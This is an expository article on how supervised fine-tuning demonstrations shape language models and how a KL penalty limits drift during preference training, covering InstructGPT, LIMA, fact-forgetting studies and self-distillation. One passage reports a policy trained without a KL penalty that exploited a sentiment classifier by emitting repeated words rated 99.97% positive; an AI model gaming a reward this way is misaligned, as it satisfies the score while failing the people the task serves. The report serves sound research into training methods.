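# How the choice of demonstrations shapes supervised fine-tuning, and how a KL penalty limits later drift

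## Demonstrations, the two training stages and the measure of drift

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers train a language model to reproduce chosen answers to chosen prompts. Each prompt with its answer is a demonstration. This stage turns a model that continues text into one that answers questions and follows instructions. A second stage, preference optimisation, usually follows. It raises the probability of answers that people prefer or that a learned scoring model rates highly. Developers often add a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the supervised model. The choice of demonstrations therefore shapes the supervised model and, when developers use this penalty, also influences the final model by keeping it close to the supervised one.

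### A model as a distribution over answers

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next; a program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is the product of these step-by-step probabilities. Writing ρ for the model, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, obtain the probability of an answer y to a prompt x by division:

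ρ(y|x) = ρ(xy) / ρ(x)

For each prompt, the model defines a probability distribution over all possible answers. This makes the model a policy, the reinforcement learning (RL) term for a rule that gives each situation a distribution over actions. Here the situation is the prompt, and the action is the entire answer.

Pretraining fits these probabilities to a very large body of text, mostly from the web, and the resulting model is called a base model. Its most likely continuation of a question may not be an answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that quiz questions on web pages tend to appear next to more quiz questions, so a base model may continue one with another. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model supplied George W. Bush and then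 continued with text about the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI built on that same base model, gave the name and the dates of Bush's two terms, then stopped. Both models could supply the fact, but later training had changed which continuations were probable.

### The InstructGPT pipeline

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the classic recipe for such a change, which OpenAI used to turn its pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of instruction-following models. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, selected with a screening test, and followed three steps: supervised fine-tuning, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Each step had its own set of training prompts.

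| Step | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of 4 to 9 model answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

The contractors had to write most of the prompts in the first set themselves because users of the raw GPT-3 seldom sent it instructions. Once an early InstructGPT was available, its users' prompts filled the later sets. The demonstrations were therefore based largely on a different population of prompts than the one the final policy trained on. They were also less varied than their total of roughly 13,000 suggests, because contractors often wrote one template instruction with several worked examples, and the researchers made multiple demonstrations from it by sampling different examples. The answers were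 short, and half of those to contractor-written prompts were 18 tokens or fewer.

Ouyang and colleagues trained the model on this set for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first pass, but contractors' ratings of its answers and its score from the reward model kept improving. The researchers chose their final supervised model by that score, so the preference data already influenced the first stage.

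The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number as a score. It is trained to score the answer a contractor ranked higher above the one ranked lower, so that the difference between two scores tracks the log odds that a contractor would prefer the first answer. The rankings are noisy, because the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

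In the last step, the policy writes an answer to a customer's prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy towards higher scores. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score, weighted by a KL coefficient, or beta, of 0.02. The penalty grows as the policy makes its answer more probable than a frozen supervised model would. This frozen model is called the reference policy. Manning's textbook chapter *Regularization* describes the reference policy generally as the model from the previous training stage.

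The paper uses two different supervised models, and "the SFT model" can refer to either. One is the baseline. The other is the reference policy, which came from a separate run of only two passes over the demonstrations, with 10% pretraining text mixed in because the researchers found that this helped the later PPO training.

Each step improved the model's outputs in the contractors' judgment. They preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons, and to the supervised baseline's in about 73%.

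### Where the penalty came from

The penalty is older than chat models. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) first trained a recurrent neural network to predict the next note in melodies from 30,000 songs. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes fell in stretches of excessive repetition. The researchers then rewarded the network for obeying rules of composition, such as staying in key. They did not trust those rules to capture good music, so they kept a frozen copy of the original network and penalised divergence from it. Repetition nearly disappeared, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A comparison network trained on the rules without the penalty drifted far from the original. By the end, its notes had an average probability of about 0.026 under the original network, no better than notes picked at random from the 38 options.

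Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to a large pretrained language model, GPT-2, with a reward learned from human choices. They also ran it once without the penalty, using a sentiment classifier as the reward. The policy produced strings such as "easily easily easily", which the classifier rated 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for randomness still produced gibberish. The text stayed readable when the policy was kept close to a model of real text.

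Their reference policy was GPT-2 itself or, for two tasks of continuing stories in a given style, GPT-2 after further training on books, rather than a supervised model in the sense used here. For summarisation, they also tried starting from a model trained on human-written summaries. On news articles, the policy that started from plain GPT-2 copied 98% of its sentences whole from the source, compared with 30% for the one with the supervised start. The contractors still preferred the policy that copied more, perhaps because copying is quick to check.

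Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) made the supervised model the standard reference point for the KL penalty in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*. They fine-tuned GPT-3-style models on Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries, then started reinforcement learning from the resulting model and penalized divergence from it. They explained that the penalty discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of output and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason assumes that the supervised model is a good one to stay close to. InstructGPT used the same setup two years later.

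### What has changed since

In many demonstration sets, other models now write most of the answers instead of contractors. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), for instance, uses 100,000 instructions for which GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, regenerated every response to keep the quality even. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, fine-tune their reasoning model on synthetic examples with a long written train of thought before the answer. The preference stage has also come to rely more on models. The training recipe in *Rufus-Air* (2026) takes only the prompts from an older set of human comparisons; the policy writes its own answers, and a publicly available reward model scores them.

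Developers can also skip the reward model by using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often follows. In this stage a rule-based checker supplies the reward, for example by comparing a final answer in mathematics with the known one. Lambert dates the name to the Tülu 3 project of 2024. A common sequence is now SFT, then DPO, then RLVR, as in Olmo 3 and in the pipeline that *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes. Reinforcement learning also takes a growing share of the computing. Lambert puts the share at about 5% for DeepSeek's 2025 reasoning model, R1, and reports that such training has grown a great deal since. Longer training against a reward gives the policy more opportunity to drift from the supervised model.

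### KL divergence and its two directions

To say how far a policy has moved one needs a measure. KL divergence compares two distributions P and Q over the same answers. It is the average, over answers drawn from P, of the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) ln( P(y) / Q(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive when they differ, and it has no upper limit. Its value depends on which distribution comes first.

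Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and training has moved the policy to 0.8 and 0.2. Reverse KL averages over the trained policy's own answers:

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ 0.193 nats

Forward KL averages over the reference's answers:

0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 0.223 nats

The gap is small here because neither distribution gives any answer a tiny probability. If the policy instead moves to 0.999 and 0.001, so that it almost never gives the second answer, reverse KL is about 0.69 nats and forward KL about 2.76. If the reference gives 0.999 and 0.001 and the policy moves to an even split, half of the policy's output is an answer the reference almost never produces. Reverse KL is then about 2.76 and forward KL about 0.69.

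Reverse KL penalizes a policy for giving answers that are very improbable under the reference, and forward KL penalizes it for failing to give answers that the reference does give. A policy that drops half of the reference's probability and keeps the rest in proportion has a reverse KL of only ln 2, about 0.69 nats, but an infinite forward KL. The penalties in the work from Sequence Tutor to InstructGPT all use reverse KL, so they guard well against gibberish and less well against a gradual narrowing of the range of answers. They do discourage collapse onto one long answer, because the reference gives any single long text a minute probability, which is why Stiennon and colleagues could count the penalty as a protection against such collapse.

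Summing over every possible answer to a real prompt is infeasible, so researchers estimate the KL divergence by sampling answers from the policy and averaging their log-ratios. Ziegler and colleagues held one of their policies at 10 nats from its reference, on continuations of 24 tokens. An average log-ratio of 10 means that a typical continuation was about 22,000 (e^10) times as probable under the new policy as under the reference. Spread over 24 tokens, this is only about 0.4 nats each, which makes the scale easy to misread. Per-token and per-answer figures differ by a factor of the answer's length, so a comparison between papers has to distinguish them.

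### The two legs of drift

From here on, drift means the change in a model's output distribution relative to a named earlier model. It happens in two stages. In the first, the demonstrations change the starting model into the supervised model, which sometimes loses abilities that the starting model had. In the second, the reward changes the supervised model into the final policy. A KL penalty measured from the supervised model limits only the second stage, because it counts the supervised model as having zero drift, whether the demonstrations improved the model or harmed it.

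The KL divergences of the two stages also don't add up to the divergence between the starting model and the final policy. If the starting model gives the two answers probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, the supervised model 0.8 and 0.2, and the final policy 0.95 and 0.05, the reverse KL is 0.193 nats for the first stage and 0.094 for the second. These sum to 0.287, but the reverse KL from the starting model directly to the final policy is 0.495. A low KL in the second stage therefore does not show that the final policy is still near the pretrained model. When training uses DPO and then RLVR, the second stage has stages of its own, and the last of these may use the preference-tuned model as its reference policy.

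The starting model also has to be specified, because "base" means different things in different papers. The base model of Olmo 3 has already seen instructions and written trains of thought in a late phase of pretraining, which Ettinger and colleagues included to prepare it for fine-tuning. Part of what supervised fine-tuning did in 2022 has therefore happened before anyone starts measuring. One variant, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, goes straight from this base to reinforcement learning, with no supervised stage. *What Broke & Why* instead starts every run from an instruct model, one that already follows instructions, which is roughly where the InstructGPT pipeline ends. Experimenters cannot always choose a base model. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, a common point of comparison for open reasoning models, has no released base version, so anyone who fine-tunes it starts from a model already trained on someone else's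 demonstrations.

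## What a model learns from a demonstration

A single loss function produces the first stage of drift, from the starting model to the supervised model. The form of this loss explains why the model learns the length and tone of demonstrations as readily as their content. It also helps explain how training on an answer that states an unfamiliar fact can damage the model's recall of facts it had already learned.

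### The loss and its gradient

Supervised fine-tuning keeps the next-token objective of pretraining. For a prompt x and a demonstrated answer with tokens y_1 to y_T, the loss is

L(θ) = −Σ_t ln π_θ(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, π_θ for the policy they define, and y_<t for the part of the answer before token t. At each position the model receives the prompt and the demonstrator's words up to that point, even if it would have written something else. The loss at that position is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the demonstrator's next token, which is about 0.36 nats if that probability was 0.7 and 4.6 nats if it was 0.01. Developers usually sum the loss over only the answer's tokens, so the model uses the prompt to make its predictions but does not learn to write prompts.

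To produce a probability, the model first computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function exponentiates these scores and divides each by their total. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, write the gradient of the loss with respect to the logit z_k of token k as

∂L/∂z_k = p_k − Q_k

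where p_k is the model's probability for the token and Q_k is the target. In ordinary SFT the target is "one-hot": 1 for the token in the demonstration and 0 for all others.

Suppose that after "The capital of France is" a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.7, "Lyon" 0.2 and "the" 0.1. If the demonstration continues with "Paris", the gradients are −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Training moves each logit against its gradient, so the logit for "Paris" rises and the other two fall, "Lyon" faster than "the". If the demonstration mistakenly continues with "Lyon", the gradients are 0.7, −0.8 and 0.1. The mistake causes a larger update than the correct answer because the model had given it less probability.

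Any unlikely token in a demonstration produces a large update, whether the token is right or wrong. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) warns that such updates can be disruptive, but without them a model could hardly learn an answer it never gives. Reverse KL does not produce these large updates. *Divergence-Routed On-Policy Distillation for Language Models* (2026) derives both gradients and shows that, as the trained model's probability for a token approaches zero, the reverse-KL gradient on that token vanishes, while the forward-KL gradient keeps pushing the token up with a strength equal to its probability under the target.

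### Matching the demonstrators' distribution

Two people would seldom answer a prompt in the same words, so the demonstrations are samples from some distribution, π*. The average loss over that distribution splits into two parts:

E[−ln π_θ(y|x)] = H(π*) + KL(π* ‖ π_θ)

The first part is the entropy of the demonstrators' distribution, which measures how varied their answers are. Training cannot change it, so minimising the SFT loss is the same as minimising forward KL from the demonstrators to the model. Lambert derives the decomposition from the definition of KL divergence by writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference, and *Ambient LLMs* (2026) applies it token by token to text sampled from a teacher model.

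If 70% of demonstrators open with a greeting and 30% do not, the entropy of that choice is 0.611 nats. A model that opens with a greeting half the time has an average loss of 0.693 nats, and the excess of 0.082 is its forward KL. The loss is lowest when the model opens with a greeting 70% of the time. If the model always opened with a greeting, the loss would be infinite, because the model would give zero probability to what 30% of demonstrators do.

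Real demonstration sets rarely contain many answers to the same prompt. With only one answer per prompt, training loss can keep falling until the model gives that exact answer a probability of 1. The model can resemble the demonstrators' wider distribution of answers only by generalising across similar prompts. Repeated passes over a small set can make it overconfident about particular wordings. Held-out loss can then be a poor guide to quality, as it was for InstructGPT. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained on 1,000 demonstrations and found that answers improved while held-out loss rose, so they chose their final model by inspecting its answers to 50 development prompts.

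### Why the loss copies every regularity

The loss does not distinguish between what makes an answer good and the habits of the person who wrote it. For example, each demonstration ends with a special token that stops generation, and the loss treats this token like any other. If the demonstrators tend to stop after two sentences, the stop token becomes probable at that point, and the model writes short answers.

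The model learns tone the same way. The loss gives no extra weight to style, but style repeats across demonstrations more than content does. An opening that acknowledges the question may recur in thousands of demonstrations, so training pushes the model toward it thousands of times, while a fact about one small town may appear only once.

If one in twenty demonstrated answers to a certain kind of question contains the same error, the policy with the lowest loss also makes that error one time in twenty. Pretraining may keep a model from picking up isolated mistakes for a while, but nothing in the loss prevents the model from learning them.

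Xie and colleagues treat this as a badly chosen target. A one-hot target implies that the demonstrated token was the only correct continuation, although most prompts allow several phrasings and several routes to a solution. They propose a blend:

Q = γ δ + (1 − γ) π̃

where δ is the one-hot target, π̃ is a distribution over plausible alternatives, and γ is the degree of trust in the demonstration. Ordinary SFT sets γ to 1. Several published variants shrink the loss on tokens that the model gives little probability, which amounts to lowering γ and leaving the remaining probability where the model already has it. The difficulty is that a low probability has two possible meanings. The token may be noise, or it may be the very thing the demonstration was there to teach. Xie and colleagues therefore fill the remainder with a mixture of the model's own predictions and those of a teacher model.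 Their method consistently did better than the ones they compared it with, across ten combinations of model and reasoning dataset. At least for reasoning, then, imitating every token exactly is not the best use of a set of demonstrations.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

If the training signal comes mostly from recurring form, a small set of demonstrations might be enough to teach that form. Zhou and colleagues tested this in 2023 on Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model. Their training set had 1,000 examples, or about 750,000 tokens. Web forums and wikiHow supplied 750 of the examples, an existing collection of language tasks supplied 50, and the researchers wrote the other 200.

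LIMA made its prompts varied and its answers uniform. It dropped answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange that were shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, or written in the first person. It replaced the usual "This article" at the start of wikiHow articles with "The following answer". The answers written for the dataset kept to one tone and often acknowledged the question before answering it.

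The researchers named the idea behind this the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. Crowd workers compared one answer from each model on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also beat a copy of the same LLaMA model trained on 52,000 machine-written examples from the Alpaca dataset.

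LIMA's 1,000 training examples contained no conversations, and in live chats the model failed on 15 of 42 turns. After the researchers added 30 dialogues, it failed on 1 of 46, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%. Thirty dialogues cannot contain much knowledge about the world, so most of the ability to hold a conversation must already have been in the pretrained model.

Other evidence in the paper is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. Crowd workers who pick the better of two answers reward form as well as substance, so the comparison does not measure knowledge separately. Zhou and colleagues also found LIMA less robust than commercial products. An unlucky sample or a hostile prompt often led to a weak answer. The training set had 13 examples that refused a harmful request in whole or in part. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only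 6 of the 10 with malicious intent, and it tended to miss malice that the user did not state outright.

### Training on answers without prompts

Deleting the prompts isolates form more strictly. In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) trained models on the answers alone, each preceded only by the marker that opens an assistant's turn. The loss therefore trains the model on π(y), the distribution of answers, instead of the usual π(y|x), the distribution of answers to a given prompt. At test time, they put the user's instruction back in its usual place.

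Researchers trained four base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on only the answers from three datasets, including Alpaca and LIMA. Human raters accepted 90% of the answers from the tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 9B and 84% from that of Gemma 2 2B. The untuned base models rarely produced a valid answer. In direct comparisons with models trained on both instructions and answers, an automatic judge preferred the answer-only 9B model 40% of the time, where 50% would have meant parity.

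Models also learned to refuse from responses alone. An and colleagues mixed 100 to 500 refusals, each with a stated reason, into 1,000 ordinary answers, again without the requests that had prompted them. Models trained on this mix refused harmful requests far more often than models trained without refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on request-response pairs, though they needed more examples, and they refused harmless requests about as often as the models trained on pairs. The demonstrations showed the models that some requests call for refusal and how a refusal is worded, but the ability to recognise such requests had to come from pretraining.

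Including the prompts in training still helped. On a test that breaks instructions into separate requirements, Llama 3.1 8B met 77% of them after training on prompt-answer pairs and 69% after training on answers alone. One instruction asked for keywords in brackets after each question, separated by semicolons. The answer-only model put them before the question and used commas. It also wrote running prose in one case where the model trained on pairs gave a numbered list. So training on pairs teaches a model to follow the details of a request and to match the format to the task.

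Many answers restate the question, so removing the prompts doesn't remove all the information in them. One of the paper's examples begins by offering to help plan a three-day itinerary in Paris, which reveals most of the missing prompt. Pretraining text also contains many questions followed by answers. The experiment therefore shows that paired demonstrations add little to what such models can do without them, but it doesn't show where the models learned to do it.

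Both kinds of training lowered the model's benchmark scores, even though they mostly changed the form of its responses. Across six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the untuned Llama model averaged 59.9%, the version trained on Alpaca's pairs 56.2%, and the version trained only on answers 54.1%. On grade-school mathematics, the scores were 55.7%, 51.0% and 43.6%, respectively.

### Later tests of the hypothesis

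Recent work suggests that a few stylistic tokens account for much of the change fine-tuning makes. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment in which a base model with 70 billion parameters wrote most of each answer, with only occasional nudges toward stylistic tokens such as "Sure". These nudges were enough to move the model into the narrow range of continuations typical of aligned models. Later text depends on the opening, so a small change in the probabilities of the first few tokens can change an entire answer.

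The original hypothesis is hard to test because it never defines "knowledge" or "format". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaces both terms with task complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given level of performance on the task. The hypothesis then becomes the claim that many difficult tasks need only a short program if the program can use a pretrained model.

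The shortest program is uncomputable, so the researchers searched for short ones, which give an upper limit on the shortest length. Their programs contained a prompt, a small set of added weights, or compressed training examples that the program unpacks and then trains on. The model is used to compress the examples, and a token to which it assigns probability p takes about −log₂ p bits, which is the token's SFT loss in bits. Examples that the model already predicts well therefore add very little to the program's length.

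Before adaptation, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised Olmo 3 32B's score to 72.2%, and one of about 151 kilobytes raised it to 78.4%. The experiments mostly used checkpoints from the end of the first stage of pretraining, so the instructions in Olmo 3's later pretraining data cannot explain the result.

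The same measurements also show a limit of the hypothesis. Critics had objected that if alignment only exposed existing abilities, performance should level off after a few examples, and often it does not. Vergara-Browne and colleagues accept this observation and include the level of performance in their definition. When they adapted the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters, its GSM8K score stopped improving only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, at 58.4%. The post-trained version reached 82.8%, and lengthening the program beyond about a kilobyte hardly changed its score. No adaptation of the pretrained checkpoint matched full post-training, although the post-training data included the GSM8K training questions, which may account for part of the gain.

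GSM8K problems need only a few steps. The result shows that a short program can elicit simple written reasoning, but it doesn't show whether demonstrations with thousands of tokens of reasoning also teach mainly a format. Imitating such a demonstration involves many more choices than adopting a polite opening, such as when to check a step and when to abandon an approach.

### Known and unknown facts

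Demonstrations do more than set a format, and this is clearest with facts. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that SFT mostly shifts stylistic tokens, and that forcing new knowledge into a model at this stage makes it hallucinate more. To study the effect of new knowledge, researchers need to know which facts are new to a given model.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, devised SliCK, a method for sorting short factual questions, such as where a place is located, into categories. They gave the base model each question with ten different sets of four worked examples, and for each set they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples. The pattern of correct answers determines the question's category.

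| Category | Most likely answer | Random samples | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Always correct | Not needed | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Sometimes correct | Not needed | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on equal-sized training sets with different shares of Unknown questions. The model learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the others. When training stopped at the peak development score, after 5 to 10 passes, the Unknown examples did almost no harm because the model had not yet learned most of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had dropped.

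A linear formula accounted for 86% of the variation in test accuracy across all their runs. It put accuracy at 36.9%, plus 7.3 points times the share of the training set made up of learned Known examples, minus 8.3 points times the share made up of learned Unknown ones. In the most extreme run, which used only Unknown examples, the model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly at the early stopping point, so it had learned the question-and-answer format from facts it did not know. By the end of training, its accuracy on those questions had fallen to 55.8%.

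Stopping training early or filtering out the Unknown examples avoided most of the damage, but neither helps a developer who wants the model to learn the new facts.

### How new facts displace old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) rebuilt this experiment to find the cause. They kept only HighlyKnown and Unknown questions and trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 of each. They measured forgetting on a separate group of HighlyKnown questions that never appeared in training. The facts are independent of one another, so a falling score on this group means the model can no longer answer some questions it could answer before.

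In the first one or two passes through the data, the model learned the format, and its accuracy on the held-out known facts peaked at 93%. That accuracy then fell by about 15 points, to 78%, as the model learned the unknown facts, and levelled off once it had learned them. When the researchers trained on the known facts alone, accuracy stayed stable and ended at 95.8%, so the loss came from learning new facts rather than from fine-tuning itself. Two larger models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each ended 11 to 12 points below a control version of the same model trained only on known facts.

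Accuracy fell more on facts the model recalled less reliably. The small model lost about 21 points on MaybeKnown questions. The pattern reversed on WeaklyKnown questions, where training only on known facts (the control) cut accuracy from around 16% to below 5%, while training on the mixture left it near 14%. The control is therefore harmless only for facts the model already recalled reliably. This fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that training on MaybeKnown examples, rather than on the most certain ones, gave the best results. Training on easily recalled facts seems to do little for recall of difficult ones, and may even suppress it.

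Kaplan and colleagues also froze parts of the small model. When they updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept 93.1% accuracy on the old ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests a model stores much of its factual knowledge, caused as much forgetting as ordinary training. They report in an appendix that in the larger models, training the whole attention block did not give this protection and only training a single component of it did, so the method may not transfer directly.

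### Three explanations

The paper compares three explanations for the forgetting. The oldest, a behavioural one, is that a demonstration stating a fact the model lacks trains it to answer confidently without knowledge, and the model may pick up the habit of guessing. The second is limited capacity, in which new facts replace old ones because the model can store only so much. The third is interference, in which the model represents similar things in similar ways, so a change made for one name also alters what it retrieves for related names.

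To tell them apart, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each to a real country. Some had labels built from pieces of real place names, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With both kinds of label, the questions, countries and training procedure were the same, and the model learned every new fact.

Accuracy on the held-out known facts fell by 39 points with a million name-like places, but by at most 4 with a million random identifiers. This is strong evidence against the capacity account, since both sets require the model to store the same number of facts. Replacing the country names with invented names or random labels made little difference, so the effect depends on the subject of the fact rather than its answer.

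The researchers also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of an identifier. Before fine-tuning, they measured how closely the model's internal representation of each type of label resembled its representation of real cities. For 10,000 facts, the model forgot more when this similarity was higher. It lost 2.1 points with random identifiers, 3.8 with names that had two pieces replaced, 7.2 with names that had one piece replaced, and 10.3 with fully name-like labels.

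A purely behavioural account does not fit these results either, because it predicts the same harm from every unknown fact. It may still explain why a model guesses about things it never knew, where a copied habit of answering would matter most. Kaplan and colleagues do not measure such guesses, since they count an answer as a hallucination only if the model answered the same question correctly before fine-tuning. The contrast between names and identifiers also cannot by itself rule out that a model learns to guess specifically when a question contains a name-like word.

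Changes in the model's internal representations make that less likely to be the main cause. The researchers tracked how far the representations of held-out entities moved during training. Under every condition, they moved by about 5% while the model learned the format. They stopped there with random identifiers but kept moving, to about 11%, with name-like places.

A simple model of memory shows why similarity should matter. Suppose the network stores facts in a matrix that turns a vector for the subject, its key k, into scores for possible answers. One training step on a new fact changes the matrix by

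ΔW = η (u_a − ū) kᵀ

where η is the learning rate, u_a is the output direction of the new answer, and ū is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The bracket is the target minus the prediction, the same quantity that drives the SFT gradient. When a user later asks about an older subject with key k′, the change shifts its scores in proportion to the overlap k·k′. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece thus pushes Milan slightly towards Greece, while the same lesson about an identifier leaves Milan almost untouched. The old answer survives until the accumulated pushes exceed the margin by which it led. Some of the simplifying assumptions do not hold in the experiments, so Kaplan and colleagues use the theory to predict the order of the effects and not their size.

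Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues had reached a compatible conclusion in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), using a small transformer trained from scratch on invented biographies. Fine-tuning on new people corrupted what the model had stored about the old ones but left its attention patterns largely unchanged. Mixing old biographies back into the data only partly helped. A network with no attention layers reproduced the main effects, which again suggests that the corrupted knowledge is stored in the feed-forward layers. In their experiment, however, old knowledge collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people, whereas Qwen forgot as it learned.

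### Self-distillation

If interference causes the forgetting, it should help to hold the model's other predictions in place while it learns. Kaplan and colleagues did this with self-distillation. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts only, which taught it the format. They froze a copy of this lightly tuned model as a teacher and then trained on the full mixture with an added KL term:

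L = L_SFT + λ KL(π_teacher ‖ π_θ)

The KL penalty compares the next-token distributions of the model being trained and the lightly tuned copy at each position of the training text. It limits how far the model drifts from that copy during supervised fine-tuning. It is a forward KL, whereas the InstructGPT pipeline uses a reverse KL. Researchers use related KL penalties to counter misaligned behaviour that spreads from narrow demonstrations.

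One model can satisfy both terms, as the gradient shows. When λ is 1 and the distributions are not rescaled, the combined gradient is twice the difference between the model's prediction and the average of the two targets. Where a demonstration states a new fact, the new answer gets at least half of the target probability, enough to make it the most likely answer. The other answers share the rest in the same proportions as in the teacher's distribution. The averaged target is the kind of blended target that Xie and colleagues describe, with γ at one half. In their main runs, Kaplan and colleagues sharpened both distributions before comparing them, which changes the proportions.

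| Training method (Qwen 2.5 1.5B) | New facts learned | Held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | None offered | 95.8% |
| Known and unknown facts, ordinary SFT | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Known and unknown facts, attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| Known and unknown facts, self-distillation | 93.4% | 90.8% |

Self-distillation cut the fall from about 15 points below the 93% peak to about 2, and the model learned almost as many new facts. When the teacher was the untouched base model, the penalty also discouraged the new format, and learning slowed. A teacher frozen after several passes had already begun to forget. A larger λ protected the old facts better but delayed learning of the new ones.

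Other ways of restraining the model did much worse. Penalties on weight changes, low-rank updates and weight decay all left accuracy on the old facts between 78% and 84%, unless they were so strong that the model stopped learning. A penalty on weights limits the size of a change regardless of which predictions it disturbs. Applying the KL term only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position worked nearly as well as the full version, while applying it to 76 random tokens had no effect. The KL term protects old facts by preserving the teacher's ranking of likely answers, where those facts and their competitors are close together.

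### A test on ordinary instruction data

Few developers fine-tune on lists of isolated facts. Kaplan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with 15,000 examples from Alpaca, in which facts appear only in passing. They used another model to find the factual content, turned it into short questions, and tracked 229 questions that Qwen 2.5 1.5B had reliably answered before fine-tuning.

Accuracy on these questions was 79.5% after ordinary SFT, 85.2% after self-distillation and 86.0% after training only the attention layers. An automatic judge preferred the self-distilled model's answers to reference answers in 52.3% of cases, compared with 50.5% for ordinary SFT and 47.2% for attention-only training. The judge's results for self-distillation and ordinary SFT are too close to separate, because repeated runs of the same untrained model differed by up to 2 points.

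The paper reports that accuracy fell by 7.4 points under ordinary SFT, measured from the highest accuracy in any run, 86.9%, which ordinary SFT itself reached after its third pass. Its final accuracy was 2.6 points, or about six questions, below that of the model before training. The direction agrees with the controlled experiments, but the effect on realistic data is much smaller, and a developer could have avoided it without a KL term by stopping after the third pass.

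## Selecting which examples to train on

Public collections of demonstrations now contain millions of examples, many of them repetitive, careless or irrelevant to what a developer wants. LIMA's success with 1,000 hand-picked examples gave researchers a reason to filter these collections before supervised fine-tuning. Picking by hand is slow, so they have looked for rules that score every example automatically. *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2024) groups these rules by the tool that assigns the score: a set of simple indicators, a trainable language model, a more powerful model or a small one. The sections below group them by the property being scored: quality, difficulty, coverage of the pool, or influence on a chosen task.

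A random sample is trivial to draw, so a selection rule is worth using only if it beats a random sample of the same size. These rules all choose among complete prompt-answer pairs. Choosing among several answers to the same prompt raises separate questions about how far training moves the model.

### Judged quality

The most direct way to select examples is to have a strong model grade each one. AlpaGasus, an early case from 2023, used ChatGPT to grade Alpaca's 52,000 examples and trained on the roughly 9,000 with the highest grades. This requires one call to the grading model per candidate. A later method, DEITA, makes grading cheaper by using two smaller models that imitate the grades of proprietary ones. One rates the complexity of the instruction, and the other rates the quality of the answer. DEITA also limits how similar the chosen examples can be.

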